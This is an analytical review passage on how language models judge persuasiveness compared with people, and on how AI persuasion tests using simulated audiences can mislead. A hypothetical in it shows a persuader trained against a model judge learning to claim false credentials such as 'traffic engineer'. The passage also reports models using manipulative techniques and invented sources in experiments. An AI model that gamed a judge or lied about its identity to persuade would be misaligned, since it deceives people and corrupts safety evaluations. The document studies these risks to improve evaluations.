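This comparison should use log-odds rather than percentage points, because a uniform change in the threshold for acceptance should move every group by roughly the same amount in log-odds. Models playing the poster accepted only 24.34% of the pathos-only replies, so that rate couldn't have fallen by 26 points. In log-odds, acceptance fell by 1.0 to 1.2 for logos-only replies and by 1.0 to 1.9 for pathos-only replies, so it fell at least as much for purely emotional replies as for logical ones.

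Replies that combined ethos and pathos are better evidence for Chen and colleagues' view. They started at 49.08%, almost level with logos-only replies at 50.1%, but fell by only 0.6 to 0.8 in log-odds. That group has fewer than 100 replies, so the difference could be due to chance. The appeals ranked in much the same order in both roles, with pathos alone last.

The team also reports that models relied on features of the wording in a more human way when they judged as observers. The largest shift towards the human values was for the length of the original post, but this is not much of an improvement because, as explained earlier, the paired design itself keeps the human effect of post length close to zero. On two features, models moved further from the human values, giving even less weight to the length of the reply and even more to first-person words in the post.

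### How people judge influence on others

People tend to err in the opposite direction. Davison named the "third-person effect" in 1983, defining it as people's tendency to overestimate how much mass communication influences the attitudes and behaviour of others (quoted in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*). Later researchers usually compare how much people expect a message to influence others with how much they expect it to influence themselves. Sun, Pan and Shen, in *Understanding the third-person perception*, combined 372 effect sizes from 106 studies and found the gap between the two to be robust.

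A parent might say that a frightening leaflet about the road outside a school wouldn't sway them but would sway other parents. The models in effect gave the opposite answer, that the message had swayed them but wouldn't sway the other person.

Chen and colleagues point out this contrast, but the human and model tasks differ. People in third-person studies estimate how much a message influences them, while a model playing the poster reports whether its view has changed. The model's "self" is also a role in a prompt, so it has no reputation for independence to protect. Among people, the gap between self and others depends partly on whether being influenced seems desirable. ChangeMyView rewards people for admitting that they were wrong, so its users might show a weaker effect, or none. To make a proper comparison, researchers would have to ask the forum's users to predict which replies earned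 deltas from other people. That experiment would also supply the missing human benchmark for simulated posters.

### Grading the text

A model's own beliefs can distort its scores when it grades how persuasive a text is. Grading might still seem safer than asking the model whether the text persuaded it, because a grader doesn't have to imagine anyone's reaction.

#### Scores that follow belief

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of short claims from 1 to 7. They inferred the models' prior beliefs from the kind of claim. Training teaches chatbots to reject harmful claims and misinformation, so a model should disbelieve such a claim and believe its negation. The prior's effect on the score is then:

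belief effect = score for the negated claim − score for the original claim

One pair was "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19." Neither sentence gives a reason. Human raters scored both 1, but a model scored the first 1 and the second 6.

Among the 12 models with published figures for the basic prompt, average gaps on harmful claims ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 1.57. The largest gap in any condition was about 3.4 points, more than half the range of possible scores.

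A grader might reasonably expect a familiar truth to convince more people than a dangerous falsehood. To rule out this explanation, the team invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom no true answer exists. They trained one copy of OLMo-3 7B on documents that praised him and another on documents that criticized him. The first copy's scores rose by an average of about 1.2 points for bare praise and fell by about 1.1 for well-argued criticism. The second copy showed the reverse pattern, with average changes of 1.3 and 1.7 points.

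This is good evidence that training on a belief can change persuasion scores. The team also highlights single sentences whose scores changed by up to six points, but the averages are a better guide. The result is weakened a little by the extreme way the belief was instilled, since the critical copy was trained 500 times on its 836 documents, and by starting scores that look erratic, with one bare compliment ("smart") at 1 and another ("compassionate") at 7.

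None of the remedies that the researchers tried removed the bias on harmful claims and misinformation:

- **Changing the instructions.** The team tested four prompts, including one that told models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed with it. For one version of the model Tulu-3, the gap on harmful claims stayed between 2.34 and 2.44 points with all four.
- **Asking for reasons.** In related tests of fact-checking, essay grading and debate judging, explicit reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions. In the worst case, OLMo's preference for the true side of a debate rose from 0.36 points to 2.86.
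- **Further training.** Tulu-3's gap on misinformation rose from 2.44 to 3.29 points after its developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It was still 3.14 after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

The researchers also say that telling models to set agreement aside made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. This is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because if the instruction did nothing, random variation would still increase the gap in about half of the conditions. The safer conclusion is that the instruction had little effect.

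The models' explanations suggest why instructions don't help much. In 88% of the cases where an unsupported claim received at least 5 points, the model acknowledged that the claim lacked evidence but still gave it a high score, often because it was "generally accepted".

If a grader's opinion of a conclusion affects its scores, then in signal-detection terms it has a different threshold for each conclusion. This matters most when researchers compare messages that argue for different conclusions. If a logical and an emotional message both argue for a lower speed limit outside a school, the grader's opinion of speed limits should raise or lower both scores. That opinion could still hide a difference between the messages if it pushed both scores to the top or bottom of the scale.

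#### Debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared model graders with people on longer texts. The texts were 631 debate speeches of about 600 words each. Expert human debaters produced 152 of them, and automated systems that predate modern chatbots produced the rest. Some of those systems combined arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The researchers gave 23 models nearly the same instructions.

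They measured agreement in two ways. In the first test, they replaced one member of each pair of human raters with a model and calculated weighted kappa. Several models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better. In the second, they checked whether the models ranked the speeches in the same order as the average human scores did. Models with at least 7 billion parameters did much better than smaller ones, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did worse than its general ability would suggest.

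The two tests sometimes ordered the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B but ranked the speeches less accurately. Sternlicht and colleagues think the smaller model's kappa was higher because its scores were spread more like people's. As with threshold and discrimination earlier, how a model uses the five-point scale is separate from how well it tells better speeches from worse ones.

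The stronger models ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2 (an early language model) about 1.5, nearly two points below the average score people gave them. The gap was smaller for speeches assembled from human-written arguments.

The researchers suggest that strong models may be more decisive, and that averaging over 15 people smooths out individual extremes. Averaging could well hide some people who are as strict as Qwen, but it doesn't explain why most of the strong models differ from the human average in the same direction. The models may be harsher on incoherent text, or the human raters may have been generous to it.

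These graders look far better than the simulated posters, but their task was easier. An average of 15 ratings is much more predictable than one poster's reaction, and the difference between a GPT-2 speech and an expert's is far more obvious than the difference between two replies in the same forum thread.

Comparing a model with a majority vote can overstate its advantage over people for a similar reason. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56.0% of the time, while a model grader matched the human majority 72.0% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. If two people agree 56% of the time, a typical person should agree with the majority of a large crowd up to about 67% of the time. The model's lead over a typical person may therefore be about 5 points instead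 of 16.

None of this agreement shows that a grader would still score accurately when a writer is trying to influence it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* reports that persuasive language can lead model graders to inflate the scores of wrong answers.

### Putting the effects on one scale

The experiments report their results in percentages, rating points, log-odds and several other units. Some of these convert to Cohen's d, the measure used earlier for fear appeals. For a yes-or-no verdict, the usual conversion is:

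d = difference in log-odds × √3 ÷ π ≈ difference in log-odds × 0.55

Dividing a change in log-odds by π ÷ √3, or about 1.81, converts it to d. This assumes that each verdict depends on whether a judgment passes a cut-off on a hidden scale of persuasion, and that judgments on that scale follow a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 1.81. The expert label in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment raised the log-odds by 1.00, so its d is about 0.55.

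The table converts results to a common scale where possible. "Yes" means two rows also come from the same messages and can be compared directly. "Unit only" means the number is on the same scale but comes from a different task.

| Judge | What changed | Reported result | d | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People as posters (Chen and colleagues) | Pathos with ethos instead of pathos alone | 41.67% → 42.86% | 0.03 | Yes, with the next row |
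| Models as posters (Chen and colleagues) | Pathos with ethos instead of pathos alone | 24.34% → 49.08% | 0.60 | Yes, with the row above |
| People as targets (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | Fear appeal instead of a comparison condition | d = 0.29 | 0.29 | Unit only |
| Models answering questions (Bajaj and Tiganj) | Expert instead of another model | Log-odds +1.00 | 0.55 | Unit only |
| Models answering questions (Kim and Khashabi) | User's message instead of side-by-side comparison | 43.6% → 56.1% | 0.28 | Unit only |
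| Models judging logos-only replies (Chen and colleagues) | Observer instead of poster | 50.1% → about 24–27% | −0.56 to −0.63 | Unit only |
| Gemini judging all replies (Chen and colleagues) | Observer instead of poster | 79.6% → 20.4% | −1.50 | Unit only |
| People as targets (Costello and colleagues) | Evidence-based conversation instead of one about pets | Belief down 7.0–7.5 points out of 100 | – | No, needs the spread of ratings |
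| People rating statements (Guan) | Scientist instead of guru | +0.64 on a 7-point scale | – | No, needs the spread of ratings |
| Models grading claims (Zahraei and colleagues) | Claim that the model believes instead of one it rejects | Up to +3.4 on a 7-point scale | – | No, needs the spread of ratings |
| People and models rating logic (Nahar and colleagues) | Stated author | Partial eta squared 0.44 for people, under 0.01 for models | – | No, one analysis used averages and the other single ratings |
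| Models grading speeches (Sternlicht and colleagues) | Nothing; measures agreement with people | Kappa and rank correlation | – | No, agreement is not an effect |

Only the top two rows compare people and models on the same scale with the same messages. That comparison still has the weaknesses described earlier, and the human value in these units could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4.

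The effects in the other rows share a unit but aren't directly comparable. Fear moved people by 0.29 standard deviations and an expert label moved models by 0.55, but this doesn't show that models respond to expertise twice as strongly as people respond to fear. The standard deviation for people measures how much their attitudes differ, while the one for models measures how much a model's verdicts vary from question to question. Regressions that adjust for other factors also tend to give larger log-odds than those calculated from raw percentages.

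The role effect is still large. Asking the models to act as observers instead of as the poster reduced their acceptance of logical replies by about as much as an expert label raised the adoption of an answer. For Gemini, the effect of changing roles was more than twice as large, even though the replies were identical.

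## What credibility weighting does to tests of model persuasion

To measure how persuasive a model is, many teams use a second model as the audience because people are slow and expensive to recruit. If the second model weighs credibility or emotion differently than people do, as the experiments above suggest for some cues, researchers can misjudge how persuasive a message is, rank persuaders in the wrong order, or train a persuader to use the wrong appeals.

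### How a test with a simulated audience works

Most of these tests follow the same steps:

1. The simulated target states how far it agrees with a claim, or researchers assign it a starting belief.
2. The persuader argues for or against the claim, in one message or over several turns.
3. The target states its belief again.
4. Researchers average the change over many claims and report it as the persuader's score.

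In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) took claims from four collections of human arguments, including ChangeMyView, and had models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to persuade a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Every score in a test like this depends on how the one target model weighs what it reads.

#### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose half of readers accept a plain message arguing for a lower speed limit outside a school. One persuader adds an emotional sentence that asks readers to picture their own child on the kerb. Another adds a credential, "I am a traffic engineer." For people, the emotional sentence adds 0.4 to the log-odds of acceptance and the credential adds nothing. For a model judge, the emotional sentence adds nothing and the credential adds 0.6.

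The plain message has log-odds of 0, so the acceptance rate is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), where x is the amount added:

| Message | Added for people | Accepted by people | Added for the judge | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Emotional | 0.4 | 60% | 0 | 50% |
| Credentialed | 0 | 50% | 0.6 | 65% |
| Both additions | 0.4 | 60% | 0.6 | 65% |

When the judge scores messages one at a time, it overstates the effect of the credentialed message by 15 points and understates the effect of the emotional one by 10. The two errors nearly cancel out for the message with both additions, so a team that checked the judge only on such messages might think it was fairly accurate.

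The judge ranks the two persuaders in the wrong order. People prefer the emotional message (60% against 50%), but the judge rates the credentialed one higher (65% against 50%).

A judge that was only too easy to persuade wouldn't cause this reversal. Suppose another judge had the same weights as people but added 0.85 to the log-odds of accepting each message. It would accept 78% of the emotional messages and 70% of the credentialed ones, so it would score both kinds too high but rank them correctly. A team that only wants to rank persuaders can therefore use a judge whose threshold is too low or too high, as long as it has the same weights as people.

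Nobody knows how large the real mismatch is, because the best comparison so far, from ChangeMyView, used so few replies.

### Training a persuader against the judge

The mismatch does more damage when researchers use the judge for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many messages, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kinds that earned the most. If the reward is the judge's acceptance, the model learns to favor the appeals that the judge weights most heavily.

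Suppose the persuader in the invented example starts by using the emotional sentence in half of its messages and the credential in the other half. Training then teaches it to use the credential every time:

| | Accepted by the judge | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.5% | 55% |
| After training | 65% | 50% |

The researchers would report a gain of 7.5 points, although the persuader had become 5 points less effective with people.

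The judge also rewards false credentials as much as true ones. A chatbot has never worked as a traffic engineer, but the judge adds 0.6 when it claims to be one, and it can just as easily claim to be a paediatrician when the topic changes. Training on this judge would therefore reward the chatbot for lying about what it is, even though the lie had no effect on people.

The same test could overstate the danger to people from a persuader that relied on credentials and changed nobody's mind, and understate the danger from an emotional persuader that won over an extra 10 people in every 100. Understating the danger is probably worse if a developer uses the result to decide whether a model is safe to release.

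Cheng and You have already trained persuaders in roughly this way, though not to study credentials. They kept the target model fixed and rewarded the persuader when the target's stance moved in the desired direction. Small models became substantially more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other target models. Cheng and You take this as evidence that the persuaders learned effective strategies.

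That may be right, but success with several models doesn't show that the strategies would work on people. As noted earlier, models seem to share many errors, and a persuader could exploit one that people don't make. Cheng and You had 45 people read 149 transcripts and assess whether the target had changed its stance by a reasonable amount, but this only checks whether the target's behaviour looked plausible, not whether the messages would have persuaded the readers.

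### A simulated target with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues tried to build a more realistic target whose beliefs form a Bayesian network, meaning that probabilities link them so that a change in one affects the others. For example, the belief that short videos reduce people's attention span might support the claim that social media are making people stupid. The team built networks for 27 claims, with an average of 3.45 supporting beliefs each. Language models supplied both the beliefs and the probabilities.

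After each message from the persuader, the target goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five separate points. It scores each one for its direction, its relevance to particular beliefs, and its use of logos, pathos and ethos.
2. A program updates the beliefs with fixed equations.
3. The language model writes a reply that expresses the updated beliefs.

The second step uses three quantities. The rhetorical force of a point, φ, depends on its appeals and on how susceptible this target is to them. Its relevance to a belief, r, runs from 0 to 1. Its support for the persuader's goal, p, also runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. The program then calculates:

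f = (φ ÷ 3) × r

u = 2 × (p − 0.5)

likelihood ratio = 1 + f × u if u is positive, or 1 ÷ (1 + f × |u|) if u is negative

It multiplies the odds of the belief by this ratio, and the change spreads through the network. For example, if φ is 1 and both r and p are 0.9, then f is 0.3, u is 0.8 and the ratio is 1.24, so a belief that started at 50% rises to about 55%.

This design lets researchers control credibility weighting directly, but it doesn't measure how much weight people give to credibility. Moore and colleagues set the weights by hand. A "logical" target responds only to logos, an "emotional" one only to pathos, and an "authoritarian" one only to ethos. No weight is negative, so adding ethos to a point can strengthen it or do nothing, but can't weaken it. In the team's human conversations, more ethos correlated with less belief change. If that reflects a real effect, the simulator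 can't reproduce it.

#### How human is it?

The team compared the network with two simpler targets, a plain language model and a model that was given a description of the network in its prompt but updated its beliefs in its own way.

| Measure | Network target | Plain model | Model with the network in its prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, out of 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
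| Error in reproducing people's beliefs | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |
| Difference between arguing for and against a claim | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | – |
| Extra movement with a naive persuader | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | – |
| Rank of the naive persuader among six | 6th | 2nd | 1st | – |

Another model, GPT-5.4, assigned the high human-likeness scores after reading the conversations and belief reports. The scores therefore measure how well each target matched GPT-5.4's standard for human-likeness, which may be wrong in the same ways as the targets. The paper reports 50 conversations per group, but the human group it drew on had only 32.

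The second row is the only one that compares the targets with people's reported beliefs. The researchers started each target with a real participant's beliefs, then compared its final beliefs with those of another person who started in a similar position. The "People" column shows the error from using one person to predict another. The network did best, but the differences are tiny and all come from one claim about social media, so it has no clear advantage over a plain model on this measure. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal.

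#### The naive persuader

The naive persuader gives no reasons and just says in every turn that the claim is true, or that it is false. The plain model's belief moved 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale with this persuader than with GPT-5, while the network's moved 6.9 points less. In one example about internet censorship, the plain model's reported belief went from 2.7% to 3.0% with GPT-5 and from 2.7% to 92% with the naive persuader.

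No people talked to the naive persuader, so there is no human figure for comparison. Still, it would be very surprising if people found a repeated sentence more persuasive than GPT-5's arguments. The result also fits the earlier experiments in which models often gave up a correct answer after a bare assertion. The network probably resists the repeated sentence because it offers no reason, feeling or credential, and so scores low on all three appeals.

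The ranking of serious persuaders also depended on the target. Moore and colleagues tested six persuaders on three targets, with 405 conversations for each pairing. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive when the target was the network than when it was either language model.

This is a reversal like the one in the invented example, but credibility may not be the cause. The researchers don't report which appeals produced the different rankings. They also have no human ranking of the same persuaders, so we can't tell which target's ranking is closest to a human one.

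### Targets that follow a rule for changing their minds

Another way to control a simulated target is to give it a mathematical rule for changing its beliefs. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took several such rules from psychology and economics. One of them, Grether's α-β model, extends the Bayesian rule described earlier. For a yes-or-no question, it becomes:

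new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β × ln(likelihood ratio)

When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. A person with β above 1 overreacts to evidence, and a person with α below 1 gives too little weight to what they believed before. Under another rule, affine distortion, a person ends up partway between the Bayesian answer and some reference belief, such as their original view.

Cheng and colleagues don't distinguish between logos, pathos and ethos. But the equation could describe credibility weighting if testimony from a claimed expert had its own value of β. Researchers could then estimate that value separately for people and for models.

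The team tested the rules on criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. The target model acted as the court and received the evidence in three rounds. Large models generally followed the rule in their prompt. When the evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted after the first round in 55.5% of cases under Bayes' rule and in 88.0% when told to overreact to evidence. Llama-3.1-8B didn't follow the rules consistently. Training small models on the rules reduced their error by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range.

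That error measures the distance from the equation's answer, not from a person's belief. The better evidence about people comes from 446 court sessions covering 56,623 cases. For each session, the prompt included values of α and β estimated from the verdicts. With stronger models, this prompt matched the real verdicts about 4.7% to 9.1% better than one that only described a persona. However, a historical court's response to evidence may be a poor guide to how a reader today responds to a stranger's credentials.

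Cheng and colleagues also trained persuaders against a mixture of targets that followed different rules. These persuaders changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more on average than persuaders trained only against Bayesian targets, even when the final target was GPT-5-mini. Examples suggest that they learned to anticipate counterarguments and to use weak evidence more carefully. Variety in training therefore seems to help persuaders persuade unfamiliar models, but whether it helps them persuade people is still unknown.

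### How developers and institutes test persuasion

The most prominent tests of whether persuasive models endanger people use human participants. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an early example in April 2024, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. It involved 3,832 people and 56 claims about issues such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated the claim again. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model tested, was about as persuasive as the human writers, who weren't experts.

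Anthropic also tried to automate the test with model judges, but their scores "did not correlate well with human judgments of persuasiveness". The researchers suggested three possible reasons: models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with what they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires. They didn't test these explanations or consider whether models weigh credentials differently than people do. The models are now very old, so the poor correlation is a reason to check newer judges but doesn't show that they fail too.

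The Anthropic prompt that produced the most persuasive arguments allowed the model to invent facts, statistics and "credible" sources. People may therefore respond to some false credibility appeals, unlike the people in the invented example. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the false sources from that of the false facts and statistics.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI originally listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to monitor dangerous capabilities. The current version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of capability, and persuasion isn't one of them. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

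These measures restrict how people may use a model, but they don't test how persuasive a new model is. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had also left persuasion off its list of risks that need more research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

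#### Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework sets levels of capability that may call for extra safeguards. A company representative told Axios that the new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Version 3.1 of the framework still includes harmful manipulation, although Google DeepMind (2026) describes this capability level as exploratory.

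In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the company's researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro try to influence people in the UK, the US and India on public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third of the 10,101 participants read information cards instead of talking to the model. The researchers measured beliefs and actions, such as agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

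They used a model judge for the narrower task of detecting eight manipulative techniques, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. They checked it against human labels on 499 of the persuaders' messages. In the policy conversations, the judge found at least one technique in 30.3% of Gemini's messages when the prompt asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when the prompt gave Gemini a hidden goal but didn't ask for these techniques. Yet the two prompts didn't differ significantly in their effects on people's beliefs or actions in those conversations.

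So counting manipulative techniques is a poor substitute for measuring their effect. The list also omits false claims of expertise, so a persuader that learned to pose as an engineer could raise its score with a simulated target without triggering the detector.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones. This was probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. A simulated target can therefore distort a test even if human judges later read the conversations, because the persuader might have written something else to a person.

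#### The UK AI Security Institute

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, run by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, not counting the persuaders. Participants rated UK policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model or a human persuader. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the models also increased charity donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

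The models' main advantage seems to be how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and writing speeds, that number fell to about 12, and they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits also changed the length and speed of messages, so this comparison can't show that the number of claims alone was responsible. But across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

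False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought their partner had lied (r = 0.05). A simulated target that knows the relevant facts might reject these claims and make a dishonest persuader look less dangerous than it is, even if the target gave credentials exactly the right weight.

The models' average effect on people had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. A test in which a simulated target reports its belief only at the end of a conversation doesn't measure whether the effect lasts.

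These tests avoid the ranking reversal because their audience is human. But they don't provide the weights needed to correct a model judge, because none of them randomly varied a credential while keeping the rest of the message the same.

### What each remedy would fix

**Hiding or swapping source cues.** Removing the credential in the invented example would stop the judge from favouring that message, but the judge would still give too little weight to emotion. It would accept both messages 50% of the time, while people would still prefer the emotional one. Hiding credentials could also conceal a real danger if people do trust false ones.

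Researchers can learn more by showing the judge every message both with and without its credential, which measures how much weight the judge gives the credential. This is easy when the credential is a label above the text, but harder when it is part of a story.

**Reporting results by appeal.** An average of 57.5% hides that all of a persuader's success came from credentials. Reporting separate figures of 65% for credentialed messages and 50% for emotional ones would show readers which part of the result to doubt, but it wouldn't correct the result. The separate figures are also hard to interpret unless researchers randomly assign the appeals.

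**Calibrating on a human sample.** Only this remedy can fix both errors in the example, but it has to adjust each appeal separately. On average, the judge accepts the two messages 57.5% of the time and people accept them 55% of the time. Lowering all of the judge's scores by 2.5 points would make the averages match, but the two messages would still be ranked in the wrong order. To fix both errors, the researchers would need to subtract 0.6 from the judge's log-odds of acceptance for a credential and add 0.4 for an emotional sentence.

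Estimating these corrections takes a reasonably large sample. Researchers would need about 390 independent human verdicts on each kind of message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 60% at the usual significance level.

A correction calibrated on one group of people and one set of messages may not apply to others. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Training a persuader also changes what it writes. If it starts inventing more impressive credentials than any in the original sample, the correction may no longer work, so researchers should test the trained persuader's messages on people too.

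**Using varied judges.** Comparing several judges can show that a result depends on the choice of judge, as Moore and colleagues' rankings did. But averaging their verdicts doesn't remove an error they share. Suppose three judges add 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to the log-odds of acceptance for a credential, and none responds to emotion. Their average acceptance is 64% for the credentialed message and 50% for the emotional one, so the panel still ranks the two messages in the wrong order.

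A panel of targets with different preset weights, as in Moore et al. and Cheng et al., would be more useful than a panel of similar chatbots. A ranking that stays the same across the plausible range of human weights is probably safe to use, but if it changes, researchers need human data to settle it.

A separate check on the persuader's claimed credentials and citations can stop training from rewarding lies. Claims about its own career are easy to catch, but someone has to look up the citations. If false credentials earned no reward, the persuader in the example would have no reason to call itself an engineer. It could still cite a real expert whose work was irrelevant, and the judge would still undervalue emotion.

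When a test measures the danger a model's persuasion poses to people, researchers should record false credentials but leave their effect in the score, because a lie that persuades people is part of the danger. They could report how persuasive the messages were separately from how many contained false credentials.

The checks on credentials and the separate results for each type of appeal take little enough effort to use routinely during development. When deciding whether a persuader is dangerous to people, evaluators should use a model judge at most to help choose which messages to test on a human sample.

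### When the model itself has to resist persuasion

Some tests use a model as the target of persuasion because they are meant to measure how the model itself responds. Suppose a council uses a language model to sort letters about the speed limit, and letters from people who claim to be traffic engineers reach the top more often. The council needs to know how the model responds to that claim, not how the average resident would. Correcting the model's scores to match the average resident's response would hide the problem.

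| Result or decision | Test of danger to people | Test of a model's resistance |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds 0.6 for an unproven credential | An error in the measuring instrument | A possible weakness in the model |
| The model responds to a naive persuader | A reason to distrust the simulated audience | A serious failure |
| The model's weights match people's | Useful | Not enough, since people can also be fooled |
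| Researchers hide the credentials | Sometimes helpful | Removes what they want to test |

A model that ignored every source would also resist false ones, so a test for the council should include credentials the model can verify, credentials nobody has checked, and credentials the model can show to be false.

Some systems need both kinds of test. If a model shortlists letters for a human official, a false credential might influence the model's selection while an emotional story influences the official's final choice. Researchers would then have to measure the model's response to all the letters and the official's response to the shortlisted ones.
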